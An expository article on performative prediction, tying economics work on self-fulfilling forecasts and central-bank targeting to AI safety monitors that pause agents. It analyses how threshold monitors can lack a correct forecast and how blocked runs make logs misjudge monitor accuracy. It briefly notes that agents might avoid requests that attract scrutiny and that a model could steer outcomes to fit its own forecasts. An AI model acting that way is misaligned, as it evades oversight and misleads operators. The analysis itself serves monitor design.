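# When an AI system acts on forecasts of outcomes its own actions determine

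## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that watches an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) and can pause or correct it. Suppose a monitor forecasts, before each step, how likely the agent is to cause harm, and pauses the agent when the estimated likelihood is high. The pause usually makes harm less likely, so the forecast changes the outcome it was about. If no harm follows, the forecast can look like a false alarm, even though the pause may be the only reason nothing went wrong.

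Economists and sociologists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. Central banks face it routinely, because they set interest rates using forecasts of inflation, which depends on those rates. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the data it is later judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers go there and the road fills up.

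### The reaction map and the diagonal

The announced forecast, p, is the probability that the forecaster reports and the actor sees. The reaction map, f, gives the probability of the outcome, f(p), after people or systems have acted on that forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after they act, meaning that f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If nobody reacts, f is constant, and the only self-consistent forecast is the probability the outcome would have had without a forecast.

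Suppose that, without review, an agent attempts one harmful action in 30 percent of runs. A monitor reports a probability of harm p for each run, and human reviewers then check a random share p of the agent's actions and stop any harmful one they find, so harm occurs with probability f(p) = 0.3 × (1 − p). If the monitor reports 0.3, which would be correct without review, harm occurs in only 21 percent of runs. If it reports 0.21 instead, the reviewers check fewer actions and harm rises to about 24 percent. The forecast matches the actual rate of harm only when p is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

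A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts. This monitor's forecasts are partly self-defeating, because the more harm it predicts, the less occurs. Monitors could also produce self-fulfilling forecasts, which bring about what they predict. For instance, a monitor that predicts data loss might pause an agent halfway through moving a database and so destroy the records that the operator wanted to protect. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) connects the difference with how people respond to what they expect of one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and so make a forecast less accurate. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and so help make a forecast come true.

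On a graph of f(p) against p, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. In the reviewing example, the curve is a straight line falling from 0.3 to 0, so it meets the diagonal once, as does any falling curve without breaks. A curve that jumps can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it, and then no announced forecast comes true. A monitor that pauses the agent above a fixed threshold can produce such a curve.

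A rising curve may meet the diagonal several times. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, which affects how much money the startup receives and how hard everyone works. An announced probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would prove correct, but 0.8 is unstable. If the curve is drawn in the natural way, it crosses the diagonal steeply at 0.8, so an announcement slightly below 0.8 makes the actual probability lower still.

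How far a forecaster must allow for the reaction depends on how the event's probability, f(p), changes with the announced forecast p. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple examples. Let q be the probability of the event if no forecast had any effect. Under "drift", f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, so the probability moves a fraction α of the way from q towards the forecast. Solving f(p) = p gives p = q whenever α is below 1, so the forecaster can ignore the reaction and report q. At α = 1 every forecast is self-fulfilling. Under "reversion", extreme forecasts pull the probability towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. Here f(p) = ψ × 0.5 + (1 − ψ)q, with ψ = 4(p − 0.5)². If q is 0.9, announcing 0.9 cuts the candidate's chance to about 0.64. To match the resulting probability, the forecaster would have to announce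 about 0.78.

### How a central bank uses its own forecast

When a central bank raises its short-term interest rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. These effects take time, so the bank has to act on a forecast of inflation, because it would act too late if it waited for inflation to appear.

*The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) describes inflation-forecast targeting, a procedure that spread from the early 1990s. A central bank using it adjusts its interest rate so that its own inflation projection meets a target. The Bank of England often stated its aim as a projection of 2.0 percent for consumer price inflation eight quarters ahead. Woodford considers this description oversimplified but useful.

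Suppose the bank's staff project inflation of 3 percent, assuming that interest rates stay where they are. The bank would raise rates in response to that projection, so 3 percent is a poor forecast. The staff try a higher path for interest rates, project again, and repeat until they project 2.0 percent. The forecast that the bank then publishes already includes the bank's response to it. If the staff have understood the economy correctly, the forecast is self-consistent in the sense that f(p) = p.

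The public reacts as well. Woodford notes that publishing the projection can directly influence how much inflation people expect, and that higher expected inflation means higher inflation now for any given level of economic activity. The interest rates assumed in the projection can also come from someone else's forecast. The Bank of England's inflation chart of May 2007 used the rates that financial markets expected the Bank to set.

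Woodford writes only about central banks, and the comparison with AI is an inference from the structure of the two problems. Harm corresponds to inflation, and pausing corresponds to the interest rate. But a central bank chooses the inflation rate it wants and adjusts the interest rate until the forecast matches, whereas a monitor with a fixed rule for pausing has to accept whatever self-consistent forecast the rule allows, if one exists.

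### From Morgenstern's doubt to the proof of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that the tools of economics and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that would change the outcome. One of his illustrations was Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. Holmes plans to take the train to Dover. Moriarty can work this out and wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover attractive again, and the reasoning continues without end.

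The sociologist Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), illustrating it with a parable set in 1932. A rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton argued that such a prophecy starts as a false belief but ends up looking true, and is hard to dislodge because the prophet can cite the bank's failure as proof. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that destroys itself, only in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which growers believe a forecast that oversupply will lower wheat prices, so they plant other crops and the oversupply never appears.

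On the reaction map, Merton's bank plausibly has two self-consistent forecasts of failure, one near 0 and one near 1, and the rumour moved the depositors from the first to the second. If so, calling the rumour simply false is awkward. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, prefers "false or arbitrary". The belief is arbitrary in the sense that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires, as Merton did only implicitly, that at least some of the people involved misread the causes, as depositors do when they take the collapse to show that the bank was unsound all along.

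Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern in 1954, and so did Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect it to be. Simon studied elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both papers showed that if the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true if it is published.

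For a single probability the proof takes a few lines. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the gap between the outcome and the announcement.

- At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative.
- At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
- If f has no jumps, neither has g, and a quantity that moves without jumps from zero or above to zero or below must equal zero somewhere on the way. There, f(p) = p.

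Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil and a square. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

The proof refutes the claim that a reaction is enough to make correct public forecasts impossible. It does not cover a forecast of the station where Holmes gets off, because that forecast has only two possible values and nothing in between. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* presents some self-defeating forecasts as unable to be accurate. A reader makes the same distinction in a comment on the essay, replying that a forecast of a continuous quantity, including a probability, normally has a fixed point, while a forecast of an election's winner may have none, and neither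 may a forecast of the half-marathon time of a friend who is determined to thwart it. One later critic of Simon objected to using continuous variables even for elections.

The 1954 theorem is sound, but continuity in one simple map guarantees less than it first appears to. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction map, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. A correct forecast can therefore exist without anyone being able to work it out. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) goes further. In its general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

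In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed what became the theory of rational expectations. In a rational-expectations equilibrium, everyone's forecasts are correct on average, given how everyone acts on them. The equilibrium is therefore a fixed point in which the whole public makes the forecasts.

### Who forecasts and who acts

In many settings, the forecaster and the actor are different parties. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. Staff give the high-risk patients extra follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. Another model predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The reaction map falls for the readmission model and rises for the mortality model because of how staff respond to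 the scores. The builder of such a model has to learn the staff's habits from outside, including how much they trust the score.

A central bank both forecasts and acts, and so does a monitor wired to a pause switch. The designer of such a system writes the rule that turns forecasts into actions, and so knows that part of the reaction map in advance, but is uncertain how the agent and its surroundings will behave after a pause.

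This loop does not need a person in it. Merton, however, thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not move the comet. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum answered with the example of a fire-control system, a machine for aiming weapons that "obeys only natural laws" (quoted in Grunberg, 1986, *Predictability and Reflexivity*). Harel's recent account takes a position between theirs. It holds that the reaction to a forecast requires agents, which have so far been human but need not be.

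The forecaster and the actor may also be the same model. For example, a language model working on someone's computer might write that its next command has a one-in-five chance of deleting files. That sentence is then in its working text when it decides whether to run the command. Because the forecast is partly about a choice the model has not yet made, the model could choose to act in a way that makes the forecast come true, an option the designers of the hospital models do not have.

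### What the proof leaves open

For an AI monitor, the first question is whether a self-consistent forecast exists, because safety rules often have thresholds, and a threshold can break the continuity that the existence proof relies on. Heitzig regards non-uniqueness as the more serious problem for oracles, because several forecasts are usually self-consistent, and the system could learn to influence outcomes through the rule it uses to choose among them. The founder's oracle, for example, would be correct whether it forecast 0.1 or 0.9, but her company's future would be quite different in each case.

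A forecast is stable if a forecaster who repeatedly announces, observes and corrects will arrive at a self-consistent forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that work published in 1954 proved that correct forecasts exist but did not address how to find them efficiently. In the reviewing example, repetition works, since 0.3 leads to 0.21, then to about 0.24, and the steps keep shrinking towards 0.23. If the founder's forecast started near 0.8, repetition would move it further from 0.8.

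When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can have an incentive to manipulate. A scoring rule scores a forecast by comparing it with what happened. Under a strictly proper rule, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are reaction maps with exactly one self-consistent forecast at which the forecaster would still score higher by announcing a different number. Requiring self-consistency doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Perdomo shows that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly on average, for every group and every announced value, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

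## When no forecast can come true

### A pause at a fixed threshold

Suppose an agent causes harm with probability 0.6 if it runs and 0.05 if a monitor pauses it, and the monitor pauses it whenever the announced forecast of harm is above 0.3. Any forecast up to 0.3 leaves the agent running, so the probability of harm is 0.6 and the forecast is too low. Any forecast above 0.3 triggers the pause, so the probability drops to 0.05 and the forecast is too high. No forecast comes true, because the reaction map, which gives the probability of harm that results from each forecast, drops from 0.6 to 0.05 at 0.3 without ever equaling the forecast.

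Moving the threshold a little doesn't help, because no forecast is correct at any threshold from 0.05 up to but not including 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6 or more, a forecast of 0.6 would be correct, because the agent would keep running. With a threshold below 0.05, a forecast of 0.05 would be correct, because the monitor would pause the agent. An operator would naturally pick a threshold between these extremes, so that running this agent counts as too risky and pausing it counts as safe enough.

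One repair is to have the monitor pause the agent at random when the forecast is exactly 0.3. If it pauses with probability r, the probability of harm is 0.6 − 0.55r, which equals 0.3 when r is 0.3/0.55, or about 54.5 percent, so a forecast of 0.3 is correct. A designer could get nearly the same result by making the probability of a pause rise steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.29 to 1 at a forecast of 0.31. The curve then has no jump, so the 1954 proof applies, and a forecast of about 0.301 comes true.

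The forecast is now right, but the agent still causes harm in about 30 percent of runs, six times as often as it would if the monitor paused it every time. The forecast also barely depends on how dangerous the agent is anymore. If the operator swaps in an agent that causes harm in 90 percent of unpaused runs, the monitor pauses it about 70 percent of the time, and both the harm rate and the correct forecast stay close to 0.3. Self-consistency is therefore no evidence of safety. In this example, it only keeps the harm rate close to whatever threshold the operator chose.

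A monitor that has both figures, 0.6 and 0.05, can compare them and pause the agent, so it doesn't need a forecast that comes true. The task is harder for a monitor that has neither figure and can detect danger only from someone else's forecast, because that forecast may already account for what the monitor will do.

### Steering by other people's forecasts

Central banks have considered putting themselves in that position. In the procedure that Woodford described, the bank's staff make the inflation projection themselves. A bank could instead use the private sector's forecasts, either those that professional forecasters publish or those implicit in the prices of financial assets. Ten years before that account, Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, asked what would happen if it did. (Ben Bernanke later chaired the Federal Reserve, the central bank of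 the United States.)

Bernanke and Woodford model an economy in which prices adjust slowly and both demand and supply are subject to shocks. They show that if the central bank keeps the private forecast exactly at its target, a policy called strict targeting, there is typically no rational-expectations equilibrium. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and more general forecast-based rules are particularly prone to indeterminacy, in which there are multiple equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but they conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit structural model of how the economy works.

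A much simpler model, constructed here for illustration and not taken from their paper, shows how the information can disappear. Measure inflation as its distance from the target, and let

inflation = s + u + noise.

Here s is a disturbance that private forecasters can see and the bank cannot, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and nobody can forecast the noise. The bank sees only the private forecast, F, and counters it with strength k, so u = −kF. The forecasters know this rule and allow for it, so F = s − kF, which gives F = s/(1 + k).

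If the bank doesn't react, the forecast equals the disturbance s. At k = 1 it is half the disturbance, and at k = 9 it is a tenth. Strict targeting would require the forecast F to be zero whatever the disturbance. But a bank that always sees a forecast of zero has nothing to react to, so u is zero and the correct forecast would have been s. Unless s is zero, the forecast can't be both zero and correct.

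The threshold monitor fails for a different reason, which is that its reaction map has a jump. In this model, inflation falls linearly as the forecast rises, so for any given s and k exactly one forecast comes true. But no rule can keep this forecast on target for every disturbance and also be used to infer the disturbance from it.

A bank that could read F perfectly would get as close to its target as it liked, by choosing a very large k. Suppose instead that it reads F with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1, and that s has a variance of 1. The variance of inflation, before the unforecastable noise, is then

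1/(1 + k)² + 0.01k².

The first term is the part of the disturbance that the bank fails to offset. The second is the bank's reading error, which it multiplies by k and passes on to the economy.

| Strength of reaction, k | Typical size of the forecast (standard deviation) | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.260 |
| 2.45 | 0.29 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.008 |

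The best k is about 2.45. At k = 10, the forecast is smaller than the error in reading it, and inflation varies slightly more than if the bank had ignored the forecast. The bank's reaction causes this loss, not any lack of knowledge among the forecasters. With the same reading error, the bank could cut the variance to about 0.01 if it had a forecast of what inflation would be without any response.

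The same algebra would apply to a monitor that restricts an agent more or less tightly depending on outside evaluators' risk estimates. If the evaluators understand the monitor, their estimates for safe and dangerous agents move closer together as the monitor reacts more strongly. Evaluators who ignored the monitor would report s itself, and the monitor could use their forecasts without difficulty. An operator who saw a run of low estimates might also conclude that the danger had passed and relax the monitor, even though the estimates were low because the monitor was strict.

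Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, derive a similar trade-off in a different way. In their model, each trader has a private estimate of the state of the economy and also hears the conventional wisdom, which is the same for everyone. Traders mostly want to guess the central bank's next move. The bank sets policy by a weighted average of the traders' average position and its own survey evidence. The more weight the bank gives the traders' average position, the more each trader needs to guess what the others will do. The conventional wisdom is a better guide to that than a private estimate, so traders rely on it more and the bank learns less from them.

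In the paper's worked example, the best weight for the bank to put on the market is 0.63. Traders then put a weight of 0.42 on their private estimates, compared with about 0.67 if the bank ignored the market. According to the paper's formula for the bank's loss, a bank that relied only on the market would lose as much as one that relied only on its survey. The best mixture cuts that loss by nearly three quarters. A bank that cannot commit to a rule in advance puts more weight on the market, 0.71, and gets a less informative signal as a result.

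A bank that could observe the conventional wisdom directly could correct for it by giving it a negative weight, and would get almost exactly the right policy. Morris and Shin don't think central banks can realistically do this. It might be easier for the designer of a monitor, who could know, for example, that all the evaluators had read the same published safety report. Either way, rewarding evaluators for predicting the monitor's decision would be a mistake, because it would give them the motive that causes the problem in this model.

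Evidence that this happens in real markets is suggestive at best. Morris and Shin point to inflation swaps, contracts that protect the buyer against inflation and so contain an implicit forecast of it. The swap rate began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. When the swap rate fell, traders who knew the central bank was watching it may have expected easier policy and pushed bond yields down. But Morris and Shin offer this as one possible explanation and leave open whether investors' demand for bond-like payments also played a part.

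### One price for a weak bank and a sound one

In the signal-loss model, forecasts shrink, but a larger disturbance always gives a larger forecast. When the response is all or nothing, this can fail. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies a regulator who watches the price of a bank's securities and can intervene to improve the bank's finances. Intervening is costly, so the regulator wants to do it only if the bank's condition is bad enough. Traders know that condition exactly, but the regulator has only the price and its own rough estimate.

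Suppose intervention adds 2 to a bank's value, and the regulator wants to step in only if the bank would be worth less than 5 on its own. If traders expect the regulator to rescue a weak bank worth 4 on its own and to leave alone a sound bank worth 6, both banks trade at 6. A regulator that sees only the price has to treat them the same way. If it steps in, the sound bank is worth 8, and if it stays out, the weak bank is worth 4, so the price of 6 is wrong for one of them either way.

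The regulator can tell the two banks apart if its own estimate is accurate enough. If the error is always less than 1, the estimate will always be below 5 for the weak bank and above 5 for the sound one. The price and the estimate together then identify the bank, though neither does alone. Bond and colleagues prove more generally that the regulator's preferred policy can be an equilibrium if the largest possible error in its estimate is less than half the gain from intervention, measured at the point where the regulator is undecided. If the estimate is very accurate, no other equilibrium exists.

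If the error is somewhat larger but still under that limit, there are also equilibria in which the regulator misreads the price. It intervenes too often if it watches a security like shares, and too rarely if it watches one whose value levels off as the bank improves, as debt usually does. If the estimate is much less accurate, there is no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for banks in a certain range of conditions because they would lose money on them. This happens even though the traders in the model know everything about the bank. The regulator's own information complements the market's, so the regulator still needs inspectors even if the market gets better.

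Bond and colleagues credit Bernanke and Woodford with observing that an equilibrium may not exist, and say their own model adds the conditions under which one does. They also cite some evidence that prices behave as the model requires. In a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, the price of a weaker bank's debt rose when examiners gave the bank an unexpectedly poor rating, presumably because investors expected supervisors to act.

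The confusion arises only when intervention raises the price the regulator is watching. If the regulator instead forces a failing bank to sell its assets cheaply to repay depositors, the bank's already low share price falls further. Each condition of the bank then produces a different share price, so the regulator can infer the condition from the price alone.

A harm forecast falls on the wrong side of that line, because pausing an agent is meant to reduce the harm being forecast. An outside evaluator who reports a 5 percent risk might be looking at a harmless agent that will keep running, or at a dangerous one that the monitor is about to pause. By analogy with the regulator, the monitor could perhaps tell the two cases apart by running its own test of the agent, even a rough one, provided the test's errors are small compared with the effect of a pause.

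Bond and colleagues consider several ways to help a regulator whose own information is poor. If the regulator watches the prices of both debt and shares, the equilibria with too much or too little intervention disappear, but there is still no equilibrium when its estimate is too inaccurate. The same is true if the regulator publishes its estimate before trading starts, and banks might then be less willing to let its inspectors in. Committing in advance to a rule based only on the price restores an equilibrium, but the regulator must then depart from its preferred policy over a range of conditions at least as wide as the gain from intervention, which is 2 in the example.

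Only one of their remedies works however poor the regulator's information is. It adds a second market, in a contract that pays 1 if the regulator intervenes and 0 if it doesn't. The contract's price shows how likely traders think intervention is, so a bank priced at 6 must be the weak one if they are certain of intervention and the sound one if they expect none. This works only if outsiders can verify whether the regulator acted.

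The remedy may not work for AI monitors. Bond and colleagues assume that a rescued bank is still worth more if it was in better condition before the rescue, so the price after a rescue still distinguishes one weak bank from another. Pausing AI agents may leave no such difference between them. If pausing brings every agent's risk down to 5 percent, a forecast of "5 percent harm, certain pause" fits a dangerous agent and a harmless one equally well. The forecast would show the monitor that the evaluators expect a pause, but not whether the agent needs one.

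### Sumner's guardrails

The economist Scott Sumner has long argued that a futures market should guide monetary policy, and he believes his version avoids the circularity. His contracts would pay out according to the growth of nominal GDP, the total value of a country's output at current prices. A reader replied to his May 2024 Econlib post about using AI to set policy with a thought experiment. An AI controls monetary policy, takes its information from this futures market and does whatever is needed to keep growth at 4 percent. Traders at first bet on what they observe in the economy. As the AI gets better at its job, betting against it becomes pointless, and the price comes to reflect traders' confidence in the AI instead. A large move in the price then means that traders think the AI can no longer control growth, and by that point it is too late for an ordinary correction.

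Sumner answered that this was the circularity problem and that it "does not apply" to his proposal. He had met the problem in his own 1995 suggestion that the Federal Reserve could use the price of such contracts as a guide. If traders expect the Fed to correct any deviation, the price stays near the target and gives no early warning. Sumner recalled in Cato Unbound (2009) that Bernanke and Woodford's paper was highly critical of this approach. By his account, they suggested using the market to find which policy setting would hit the target, and he has designed his proposals around that idea.

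*A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner, 2013) sets out one version, in which the Fed offers to buy or sell unlimited contracts at a fixed price, so the trades set monetary policy instead of moving the price. In an example from a Mercatus Center summary of the plan, each dollar that traders bet on high growth might cause the Fed to sell $1,000 of securities, which tightens policy, and each dollar bet on low growth would cause it to buy the same amount.

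Under the later guardrails approach, which Sumner explained on Econlib in 2017, the Fed would offer to sell unlimited contracts at a price corresponding to 5 percent growth and to buy them at a price corresponding to 3 percent. It could otherwise run policy as it liked, without watching any price or even setting up a market. People who expected growth above 5 percent would buy from the Fed and profit if they were right, and people who expected growth below 3 percent would sell. The Fed would lose money if it let growth leave the band.

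This answers Bernanke and Woodford's objection as it applies to the price, because the Fed no longer tries to learn from it. But the Fed still learns from whether people come to trade, and the circularity can return there. Zachary David, in *NGDP Futures Targeting Is A Pretty Goofy Idea* (2016), traced how this happens in the automatic version. A trader who expects low growth sells a contract, the Fed responds by loosening policy, growth is now likely to be higher, and the trader's contract loses value. The trader therefore loses money by passing on correct information. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, similarly find in a formal model that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know when a government learns from a price and corrects the problem.

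David also describes a way to manipulate the automatic version. A trader could buy assets that gain from looser policy, sell many contracts so that the Fed loosens, sell the assets at a profit, and buy the contracts back at the same fixed price. Sumner replied that other traders would bet the other way and make money at the manipulator's expense. David was not persuaded, because the Fed is the only dealer in this market and the manipulator doesn't need any other trader.

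Woolsey (2013), who is sympathetic to the idea, examines it most carefully in *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem*. Woolsey finds that if the central bank can change policy only after someone trades, the problem returns in a "slightly different and weaker" form. Speculators trade only if they expect growth to miss the target. But if their trades would make the bank put growth back on target, they would gain nothing, so they don't trade and the bank doesn't act. In practice, Woolsey expects them to trade until the expected miss is too small to cover their costs and risk. Everyone, including the bank, would then know that growth was going to miss the target by roughly the amount at which trading stopped.

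This reasoning is fairly reassuring when applied to the guardrails. Suppose growth is heading for 2.5 percent, a trade costs the equivalent of 0.2 percentage points, and the bank changes policy only in response to trades. Traders sell contracts at 3 percent, the bank loosens, and the selling stops when expected growth reaches 2.8 percent, by which point the market has corrected more than half of the miss. But if growth is heading for 3.1 percent, nobody trades, and the bank learns only that growth is probably inside the band or close to it.

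Sumner has argued that a lack of trading is no objection to the contracts. In a reply to David on Econlib, he compared them to highway guardrails, which do their job even if no car ever touches them. *NGDP futures targeting*, a 2016 post on his blog The Money Illusion, goes further and treats light trading as a sign of success. He writes there that the Fed can already do a perfectly adequate job, and that the market is mainly there to frighten officials into doing it, because they would hate to explain to Congress that they had caused a recession and lost a fortune betting on it.

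Both that argument and Woolsey's own solution depend on the bank already knowing roughly what to do. Woolsey lets the bank change policy whenever it sees fit, with or without trades, so it never has to wait for a signal that speculators have no reason to send. Woolsey also expects traders who disagree strongly to keep trading, since each expects to profit from the other's mistake. This is a good answer for a central bank with hundreds of economists, but a monitor that learns of danger only through other parties' forecasts could use the same freedom to act without trades only by guessing.

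If the threshold monitor from the start of this section were turned into a market, it could miss a risk that an evaluator knows about. Suppose it sells contracts for 30 cents that pay $1 if the agent causes harm, and pauses the agent if anyone buys one. An evaluator who knows that the risk is 60 percent would expect to make 30 cents per contract if the agent kept running. But buying a contract pauses the agent, which lowers the risk to 5 percent, so the evaluator would expect to lose 25 cents per contract. An evaluator who understands the rule therefore doesn't buy, and the agent runs with a 60 percent risk of harm.

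Sumner has proposed subsidising trade in his market, for example by paying extra interest on the money traders deposit as security. With a subsidy of just over 25 cents a contract, the evaluator would give the warning. But someone who bought the contract on a harmless agent, whose risk was 0.05 all along, would have the same expected loss and collect the same subsidy. Once the monitor has paused both agents, the payouts don't show which warning was worth paying for.

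## Why past accuracy misjudges a forecast that guides action

Once a monitor has paused an agent, nobody finds out what the agent would have done. An operator who judges the monitor by how often its warnings came true is therefore relying on outcomes that the warnings changed. This can make a forecast look much worse or much better than it is, depending on how people respond to it.

### An indicator that looks useless because it works

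Central bankers ran into this problem when they looked for earlier signs of inflation. In the 1980s, the link between the money supply and spending seemed to break down in the United States, and Federal Reserve officials suggested watching commodity prices, exchange rates or the gaps between different interest rates instead. Economists tested whether each of these indicators had helped forecast inflation in the past. In *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, Woodford (1994) argued that such tests can't determine which indicators a central bank should use.

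His simplest example uses the previous section's equation, inflation = s + u + noise, but here s is an indicator the bank can see for itself. If the bank does nothing, its effect on inflation, u, is zero, so inflation moves one for one with s. A regression of inflation on s, which fits a straight line to past data, then has a slope of 1.

Suppose the bank wants inflation to vary as little as possible. It can't control the noise, but it can cancel s by setting u = −s. Inflation is then pure noise, and the same regression has a slope of zero. A researcher who saw only the data would conclude that s doesn't help predict inflation. If the bank stopped watching s for that reason, the slope would return to 1 and inflation would again rise and fall with s.

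The regression slope measures the fraction of s that the bank failed to offset, regardless of how useful s was as a warning. If the model is extended so that the bank sets u = −ks, the slope is 1 − k. The slope is 0.5 if the bank offsets half of s, and −0.5 if it overreacts by half (k = 1.5).

Woodford didn't find it very useful to interpret a slope of zero as advice to carry on as before, because someone would first have to work out the bank's current rule, which the bank itself might not know. He asked whether a new member of the Fed's board would have to adopt their predecessor's opinions. The best response to s could also change once the bank began using another indicator. The problem was real, since the economist Marvin Goodfriend had argued that a gap between interest rates had guided the Fed for at least a decade.

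### Causes and expectations

Woodford also distinguished two reasons why an indicator might forecast inflation. It may measure or respond directly to the causes of inflation, as output does when demand is higher than firms expected when they set their prices. Or it may reflect what other people expect, as bond yields do, which appealed to supporters of the new indicators because investors might spot inflation early. Woodford put more trust in indicators of causes, because they show the pressure on prices whether or not investors have understood it, and whether or not the bank will let inflation develop. Investors' expectations already allow for what they think the bank will do.

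He illustrated this with a bank that reacts to published forecasts of inflation. As in the previous section, forecasters who allow for the bank's reaction shrink their reports, so the bank can never cancel s completely by reacting to them. Past data don't reveal this problem if the forecasters shrink every report by the same factor, because the reports are then perfectly correlated with s and have the same forecasting record. Yet a bank that can see s should react to s instead.

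In a more detailed model, Woodford found the same contrast between output and the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates. The two move together when the central bank holds the money supply constant, so they forecast inflation equally well. But reacting strongly to the interest-rate gap can allow expectations of inflation to become self-fulfilling, while the bank can react to output as strongly as it likes without this risk.

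An AI monitor might see an agent request permission to delete backups and also receive a risk estimate from an outside evaluator. The request would be evidence about a cause of harm, while the estimate would partly reflect what the evaluator expected the monitor to do. By Woodford's reasoning, the monitor should give more weight to the request, even if both predicted harm equally well in testing. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent might learn which requests attract attention and avoid making them. Woodford left open which indicators are closest to the causes of inflation, since that depends on having a good model of the economy.

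### A log in which the dangerous runs look safe

The same effect can make an accurate monitor look inaccurate on its record. In a constructed example, an agent carries out 1,000 runs, 100 of which would cause harm if nobody stepped in. The monitor flags and blocks 95 of these, along with 45 harmless runs, and a block always prevents the harm.

| | Runs | Harms in the log | Harms if nothing were blocked |
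|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | 140 | 0 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 860 | 5 | 5 |

In the log, none of the flagged runs caused harm and about 0.6 percent of the others did, so a flag looks like a sign of safety. Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. This monitor's true AUC is 0.95, but calculating it from the log gives 0.43. A monitor retrained on the log would learn to treat the warning signs as evidence of safety.

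The low rate of harm in the unflagged runs does not prove that the monitor works, even to someone who knows that the flagged runs were blocked and ignores them. A much safer agent could have produced the same log. Suppose only 5 of its 1,000 runs would ever have caused harm, and the monitor missed all 5 while blocking 140 harmless runs. The log would again show no harm in 140 flagged runs and 5 harms in 860 others. One of these monitors prevented 95 harms and the other prevented none, but the operator cannot tell which is which from the two columns they can see.

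Doctors face a version of this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors give fluids in time and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate, and doctors may stop using them.

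### A medical model that stays accurate and does harm

A forecast can also keep a good record because people acted on it badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and continues treatment only for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

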